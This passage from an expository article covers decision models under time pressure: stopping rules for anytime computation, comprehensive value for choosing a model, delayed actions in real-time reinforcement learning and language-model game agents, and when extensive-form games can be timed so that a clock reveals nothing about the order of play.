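| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The program should stop after three seconds. A model without time includes only the second column, which keeps rising, so it provides no reason to stop. As with the driller's lease, the best computing time depends on how fast the situation changes. If the chance of a change were 0.01 a second, the program should compute for six seconds, and if it were 0.5, for only one second.

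The example assumes the program has an answer ready whenever it stops. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such methods "anytime" inference because they can return a valid solution at any point and improve it with more time. If the program had no answer until the fifth second, the best it could achieve would be 0.57.

The agent does better if it can check the situation again. Suppose it checks after three seconds, acts if nothing has changed, and otherwise starts over for another three seconds. The probability of success rises to 0.638 + (0.271 × 0.638) ≈ 0.81, provided the extra time does no other harm.

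A static influence diagram can represent the version without the check if the analyst adds a decision node for the number of seconds and chance nodes for whether the answer is right and whether the situation has changed. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, extends a diagram for medical diagnosis in this way, with nodes for the cost of computing and for a decision about how to reason. His "comprehensive value" of a computation combines the value of the answer with the costs of obtaining it, including delay.

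Deciding how long to compute also takes time, which seems to require another decision about how long to spend deciding. An analyst can avoid this regress by working out the stopping rule beforehand. In the example, the program needs only the instruction to stop after three seconds.

### Choosing a model that is quick enough

Xiang and Poh use comprehensive value to choose between coarser and finer versions of a decision model. For a model m, they define it as

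comprehensive value of m = u*(m) − c(m)

Here u*(m) is the highest expected utility from model m, and c(m) is the utility lost to the time needed to solve it. The best model has the largest u*(m) − c(m). The table applies this rule to three invented models.

| Model | Seconds to solve | Expected utility | Value if each second costs 0.01 | Value if each second costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
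| Medium | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Fine | 30 | 0.83 | 0.53 | −0.67 |

The medium model is best at the lower time penalty and the coarse one at the higher. But finding u*(m) for all three requires solving them all, which takes 36 seconds. Xiang and Poh acknowledge that the rule is intractable in this form. Their practical version uses a knowledge base of models prepared in advance. The program first works out how much time is worth spending, then picks the best model it can solve in that time. At the lower penalty, computing for five seconds instead of one gains (0.80 − 0.70) − (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.06, which they call the expected value of computation.

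A more serious weakness of the rule is that a model can yield a high expected utility by leaving out something bad. The static diagram of the heart monitor, for example, overvalued treatment when the reading was three minutes old. The rule would select that diagram because it is quicker to solve and has a higher expected utility, and the doctor would give a harmful treatment. The analyst should instead test each model's policy in the most detailed model available, which she can do while preparing the knowledge base.

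Subtraction is also not always the right way to account for delay. In the stopping example, the two probabilities multiply, so a delay reduces the value of a good answer more than that of a poor one. Horvitz's more general definition allows the value of the answer and the cost of computing to depend on each other. Xiang and Poh report no test of their rule.

### An action that takes effect one step later

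In reinforcement learning, the simulated environment usually pauses while the agent chooses an action, but a real robot's surroundings keep changing. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a framework in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose. The action it chooses during one step takes effect at the next, and until then the environment responds to the agent's previous action.

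Suppose a robot on a row of numbered cells should stop at cell 6. It can move forward, move back or stay. Its policy is to move towards cell 6 and stay there, which works if the environment pauses while the robot computes. With a one-step delay, the same policy gives the following result.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Pending action | Forward | Forward | Stay | Back | Back | Stay | Forward |
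| Newly chosen action | Forward | Stay | Back | Back | Stay | Forward | Forward |

The robot moves back and forth between cells 5 and 7 forever and spends only a third of its time on the target. The policy depends on the robot's cell but not on its pending action. At step 0 the robot is in cell 5 and about to move forward, so it should choose to stay. At step 5 it is in cell 5 again but not about to move, so it should choose to go forward.

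Ramstedt and Pal therefore make the pending action part of the state. If sₜ is the observed state, aₜ the pending action and π the policy, then

P(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Nothing on the right is older than step t, so the pair has the Markov property. The cell alone lacks this property because the robot's next cell also depends on a choice it made one step earlier. A policy that uses the pair chooses "stay" at step 0, and the robot stops at cell 6.

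Ramstedt and Pal prove that acting in real time is equivalent to taking turns with an environment enlarged in this way. The standard framework can therefore represent a known delay, just as a static diagram can. An influence diagram with no-forgetting would include the pending action automatically, unless an analyst simplified the policy to depend only on the present state.

In simulated robot tasks, a standard learning algorithm did worse in real time than when the environment paused while it computed. It had to learn from experience that each action it chose became the next pending one. Ramstedt and Pal's algorithm has this built in, and in real time it learned faster and scored higher than the standard algorithm. In four of six tasks it also beat the standard algorithm with pauses. They suggest this was because it used a single merged neural network, so the result does not show that delay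 is harmless.

### Longer and varying delays

With a longer fixed delay, the state has to include more pending actions. If each action responds to an observation three steps old, the agent needs that observation and the three actions since:

(sₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁)

Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning becomes unstable when the state leaves out the actions taken since the last observation. What follows an old observation depends on those actions, which depend on the agent's policy, and the policy changes as the agent learns. The environment's rules therefore appear to change during training, although they are fixed. Adding the actions to the state solves this problem but makes the state larger. With 100 states and four actions, a one-step delay gives 400 combinations and a five-step delay gives 102,400.

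If the delay varies, the state must include how long each computation has been running as well as the pending actions, much as the model of a stable patient needed a count of stable months. For example, if the robot's computation sometimes takes one step and sometimes two, a robot in cell 5 with a forward move pending may or may not be in cell 6 at the next step. If several computations run at once, one that started later may finish first.

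In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) run several computations at once. If choosing an action takes ten frames of a video game, an ordinary agent acts once every ten frames, and a default action such as "do nothing" fills the gaps. Riemer and colleagues start ten computations one frame apart, so an action is ready for every frame, but each action responds to a screen ten frames old.

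They divide the resulting loss into three parts, which come from learning, inaction and delay. Staggering can remove the loss from inaction but not the loss from delay. In the worst case, the loss per action from delay grows at least in proportion to 1 − pⁿ, where n is the delay in steps and p is the probability of the most likely next state when the environment is least predictable. If p is 0.9 and the delay is three steps, 1 − pⁿ is about 0.27, the same as the chance that the situation has changed in the stopping example. In a fully predictable environment, 1 − pⁿ is zero however long the delay.

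Riemer and colleagues offer two ways to handle varying delays. The agent can hold back every action until the longest computing time has passed, which keeps the delay constant and makes learning easier, or it can let the delay vary, which requires fewer computations at once. Suppose a computation takes one step 90% of the time and five steps otherwise. The constant delay would be five steps and require five computations at once, while the varying delay would average 1.4 steps and require only two.

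Staggering also makes it harder to include the pending actions in the state, because when one computation starts, the others are still running and have not yet produced their actions. Anokin and colleagues avoid this problem with a neural network whose layers all work at the same time. Shortcuts take the newest observation and actions directly to the last layer, while older observations pass through more layers, so the most recent information is only one layer's computing time old.

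Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on simulated video games. In Tetris, at about 60 frames a second, agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play with networks of a million parameters or more. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with about a billion parameters. The effect of the remaining delay varied between games. Agents surpassed human players at Krull, which is fairly predictable, but human-level play was very hard to maintain at Boxing, because the opponent is erratic. Each computation ran on its own processor core, so an agent needs much more hardware to act this often.

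### Language models in games that do not pause

Language models can reason for minutes before they act. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested the effect of this delay in three games that continue while the model reasons: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time. The game advanced after a set number of tokens, using a default action if the model had not chosen one.

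The experiments compared three agents built from DeepSeek models. A reactive agent chose an action at every step with little reasoning. A planning agent reasoned for as long as it needed. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran two models at the same time, and the faster one could read the slower one's unfinished reasoning before choosing each move. Each agent played 32 times in each setting and was scored from 0 to 1.

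When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent was never late, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. A reasoning model cut off at a token limit was not an anytime method. It usually had no usable action when its reasoning stopped, so it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent.

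Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with six minutes for each step of the game.

| Game | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Six minutes is a long time for one move in a simple game, but at about 0.047 seconds per token, these models could generate only about 8,000 tokens in that time. A faster model could produce the same reasoning with less delay.

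AgileThinker divides the work between two models in a fixed way. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small model to decide when to stop reasoning. They used Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game, and tested each agent on familiar tasks and one new task per game. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50.

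| Agent | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that pause | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| AgileThinker, using the model trained with pauses | 60% | 52% |
| Trained with a fixed limit on reasoning | 43% | 54% |
| Trained in real time with all three techniques | 18% | 31% |

The three techniques were to train the model in games that did not pause, to show it each new state while it was still reasoning, and to start with slow games and gradually speed them up. On the familiar Snake tasks at 50 tokens per step, training with pauses gave a reward of 0.02 out of 1. Training without pauses raised the reward to 0.55, showing new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the games raised it to 0.85. At 200 tokens per step, showing new states helped more than the gradual speedup, raising the reward from 0.56 to 0.94.

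The agents also failed in different ways. In the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the agent trained with pauses lost every game because a car hit the frog before it moved. The agent with a fixed limit always moved in time but lost 76% of games through bad moves. The agent trained with all three techniques won 69% of games, lost 19% by moving too late and lost 12% through bad moves.

Schneider and colleagues tested only one model, with four billion parameters, in simple two-dimensional games, so larger models in other settings may behave differently. They also sped up the environment gradually, which requires control over how fast it changes. A robot's trainers can have that control in a simulator but not on a real road.

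## Two players who can read a clock

Time can matter even when nothing is slow, because a player may learn something from the hour at which her turn comes.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann or Bob moves first, and nobody tells them the order. On their turn, each player guesses whether they are first, winning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. As the game is described so far, each player is equally likely to be first or second, so each expects to win 1/2 whatever they guess. But if the first turn is at noon and the second at one o'clock, and both players know this, a player with a clock can guess right every time and win 1.

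### Influence diagrams for several players

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003; first presented in 2001) extends influence diagrams to several players. Each player has her own decision and utility nodes, and all players share the chance nodes. Information arcs work as before.

In one of their examples, a woman considers poisoning a neighbour's tree that blocks her view of the ocean. The neighbour can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether she poisoned it, and he decides whether to call a tree doctor. She then decides whether to build a patio, knowing whether the doctor came. An information arc therefore runs from the tree's sickness to his decision, and another from his decision to her decision about the patio.

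The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. The diagram can make one much easier to find, because it shows which decisions depend on which others. Here the analyst can first work out the neighbour's rule for calling the doctor, then the patio decision and finally the poisoning decision. In the 2001 version, Koller and Milch used this method to solve a game with 34 landowners in about 81 minutes, although its game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ endings.

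A game tree is a decision tree for several players. It uses information sets to represent what a player knows, each set grouping the points she cannot tell apart. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who does not know whether a threat of retaliation is serious or a bluff, so her two possible situations form one information set. When Koller and Milch convert a diagram into a tree, they put two points for the same decision in one information set exactly when the variables with arrows into that decision have the same values at both points.

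Ann and Bob's diagram has a chance node for the coin and a decision node for each guess. Each player's utility depends on the coin and on that player's own guess. No arrow enters either decision, so in the diagram neither player knows anything about the order. This matches what they have been told, but it omits what they can work out from the time. Their game tree omits this too, because it puts each player's two possible turns in one information set.

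### Hiding the order behind a random hour

The organiser can hide most of this information by starting at a random time. Suppose she draws the hour of the first move uniformly from hours 1 to n, and the second move follows one hour later. The players know this procedure but not the hour she drew.

If Ann is first, she moves at one of the hours 1 to n, each with probability 1/n. If she is second, she moves at one of the hours 2 to n + 1, again with probability 1/n each. At any hour t from 2 to n, Bayes's rule gives

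P(first | hour t) = (½ × 1/n) / (½ × 1/n + ½ × 1/n) = ½

so the clock is no help to her. She learns the order only at hour 1, when she must be first, or at hour n + 1, when she must be second:

P(Ann learns the order) = (½ × 1/n) + (½ × 1/n) = 1/n

She then wins for certain, and otherwise she wins half the time, so her expected winnings are ½ + 1/(2n).

| Possible starting hours | Probability that Ann learns the order | Ann's expected winnings |
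|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

Keeping the probability to 1% therefore requires 100 possible starting hours, so the organiser must set aside more than four days for two guesses an hour apart. The same holds for Bob. The probability that either player learns the order is 2/n, so keeping that to 1% requires 200 starting hours.

The calculation also applies if nobody randomises but the players don't know when the game began. A player who thinks that each of 100 starting hours is equally likely is in the same position as one who faces a random draw.

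### Which games can run on a timetable

Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2016), in *Timeability of extensive-form games*, ask which games people with clocks can play without learning more than the game tree allows. They define a deterministic timing as one that gives every point in the tree a non-negative time, at least one unit later than the time of the point before it. The timing is exact if all points in the same information set have the same time, and a game that has an exact timing is called exactly timeable.

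Ann and Bob's game cannot be timed exactly. Each player's turn would need a fixed time, but Ann's would have to be earlier than Bob's if the coin puts her first and later than his if it puts him first. Randomising the times does not help. The time of a turn would reveal nothing about the order only if each player's turn had the same probability distribution over times whether that player went first or second. Ann's average time would then have to be both earlier and later than Bob's.

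Jakobsen and colleagues prove that a simple test determines, for every game, whether it is exactly timeable. The analyst shrinks each information set to a single node and keeps the arrows between them. The game is exactly timeable if and only if the resulting graph has no directed cycle. Ann and Bob's game is not exactly timeable, because the arrows between their nodes run in both directions and form a cycle. A computer can run the test in time proportional to the size of the game tree.

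Many ordinary games can be scheduled so that a clock gives the players no extra information. In poker games where every action is public, players can act one after another. Sometimes it is enough to leave a player's time slot empty when she does not play. Suppose Ann plays only if a coin lands heads, always before Bob, and Bob is not told whether she has played. If her turn is at noon and his is at one o'clock whether or not she plays, Bob cannot tell from the clock whether she played.

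The definition requires time between successive moves, so Ann and Bob cannot both guess at noon in separate rooms. Jakobsen and colleagues defend this requirement with a variant in which the second player gets a turn only if the first guessed correctly, so the organiser must see the first guess before she knows whether to ask for the second. She could still ask both players in advance what they would do if they got a turn, but Jakobsen and colleagues reject this because it departs from the natural meaning of a game tree and would equally allow games in which players forget what they knew.

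Other papers use similar terms differently. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) counts a game as timeable only if all points in an information set come after the same number of moves. The game with the idle hour meets this condition only after the analyst adds a dummy move for the hour when Ann does not play. Luckraz (2026) uses a weaker notion in *Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games*, which merges two information sets if each can come before the other. Ann and Bob's game satisfies this weaker notion, although a clock would still reveal the order in the noon and one o'clock version.

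### How much time the disguise needs

For games that fail the exact test, Jakobsen and colleagues measure how much a random timetable reveals. A player's timing information is the times of all her own moves so far. The timetable is an ε-timing if, for any two points in the same information set, the probability distributions of this information differ by at most ε in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Ann and Bob's random hour is an ε-timing with ε = 1/n.

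No timetable that fits into the same n + 1 hours can do better for both players. The second move comes at least an hour after the first, so at least one player must move, on average, an hour or more later when going second than when going first. Jakobsen and colleagues show that two distributions within a span of n hours differ by at least 1/n if their averages are at least an hour apart.

They also prove that every game has an ε-timing for every ε above zero, so an organiser with unlimited time can hide the order of moves as well as she likes. For two players with one move each, the time needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Adding a third player, also with one move, only doubles the number of starting hours, because the first and last moves are then two hours apart.

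The time grows much faster if players move more than once, because they can measure the gaps between their own moves. Suppose chance assigns three players to three roles. One player makes the first and last of six moves, another makes the second and third, and another makes the fourth and fifth. The player with the outer moves waits longer between them than the other two players' waits combined. To hide this, the timetable must let the gaps vary so widely that a long wait is hardly any evidence of having the outer role. Jakobsen and colleagues' proof implies that some runs of this game must last at least

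2^(1/(2ε)) units of time

With ε = 0.01 and one-hour units, this is 2⁵⁰ hours, or about 130 billion years.

Larger games can need far more time. For any whole number r, there is a game with 16r + 3 players, each with at most 3r moves, in which the time needed is at least a tower of r twos with 1/ε at the top, once ε is small enough. For r = 2, this means 35 players, at most six moves each, and at least 2^(2^(1/ε)) units of time. In practice, nobody can play such a game as drawn. However, the players in these games make no real choices. Jakobsen and colleagues built the games for the proof and leave open whether more natural ones need less time.

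Even with clocks so inaccurate that the organiser can make any interval seem up to twice as long or half as long as it is, some games still need towers of this kind. Every game becomes exactly timeable only if the possible distortion grows without limit as the interval gets longer.

### The clock as one more observation

The static form can handle this game if the analyst includes the clock as an observation, which Ann and Bob's diagram omits. She can add a chance node for the starting hour and one for the hour of each player's turn, with an information arc from each player's hour to that player's guess. As with the driller's lease, the ordinary solution methods then give the right answer, here ½ + 1/(2n) for each player.

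But the reply concedes that the game with a clock is a different game. Jakobsen and colleagues also describe it as a new game, in which chance first picks a timetable. In the original game, no guess is better than any other, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. With turns at noon and one o'clock, the only equilibrium is for both players to guess correctly.

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, a player with at most m moves can gain at most mε by using the information in an ε-timing. When ε is small, an equilibrium of the original game is therefore nearly an equilibrium of the game with a clock. The theorem does not rule out other equilibria in the game with a clock, and it is of little use if the game must last billions of years to make ε small.

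Ann and Bob both gain from the clock, but in other games it can make everyone worse off. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2023) tests a model by Gallice and Monzón in which four players decide in turn whether to contribute to a common fund. The organiser triples the contributions and shares them equally. Each player sees how many of the previous two players contributed, but players three and four are not told whether they are third or fourth. Suppose everyone contributes unless they see that someone did not. A player who sees two contributions of 1 then faces these payoffs.

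| Her position | If she contributes | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2.25 |
| Third or fourth, equally likely | 2 | 1.875 |

If she does not know her position, she should contribute, and there is an equilibrium in which all four do and each earns 2. Now suppose the turns come at noon, one, two and three o'clock, and everyone has a clock. The fourth player keeps her money. The third can no longer influence anyone, so she keeps hers too, and the same reasoning applies to the second and then the first. Nobody contributes and everyone earns 0. An analyst who left the clock out of the diagram could predict that all four players contribute when, in theory, none would.

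Real players only partly follow the theory. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with 96 people, about a quarter behaved as the model predicts, and most of the others either contributed if somebody before them had or contributed regardless. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) found no support for the idea that hiding the order of play promotes cooperation. Most of its 85 subjects put their own payoff first, and they cooperated about as often after seeing two defections as after seeing two acts of cooperation.

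Some researchers avoid the problem by building a clock into every model. In the framework of *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), every player observes something at every step and so can count the steps. If the players also have perfect memory, the games that fit this framework are exactly the timeable ones. The paper treats non-timeable games as "pathological". Jakobsen and colleagues argue that such games cannot model any real strategic situation, because nobody can enforce their information sets.

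That goes too far, since economists have run the contribution game with hidden positions in a laboratory, even though it also fails the exact test. Anwar and Georgalos asked each subject what she would do in every situation she might face, and a computer then worked out the result. No subject had to wait for earlier players, so the timing of a turn did not have to reveal her position. Jakobsen and colleagues reject this solution as unfaithful to the game tree, but it keeps the order hidden without days of random delay.
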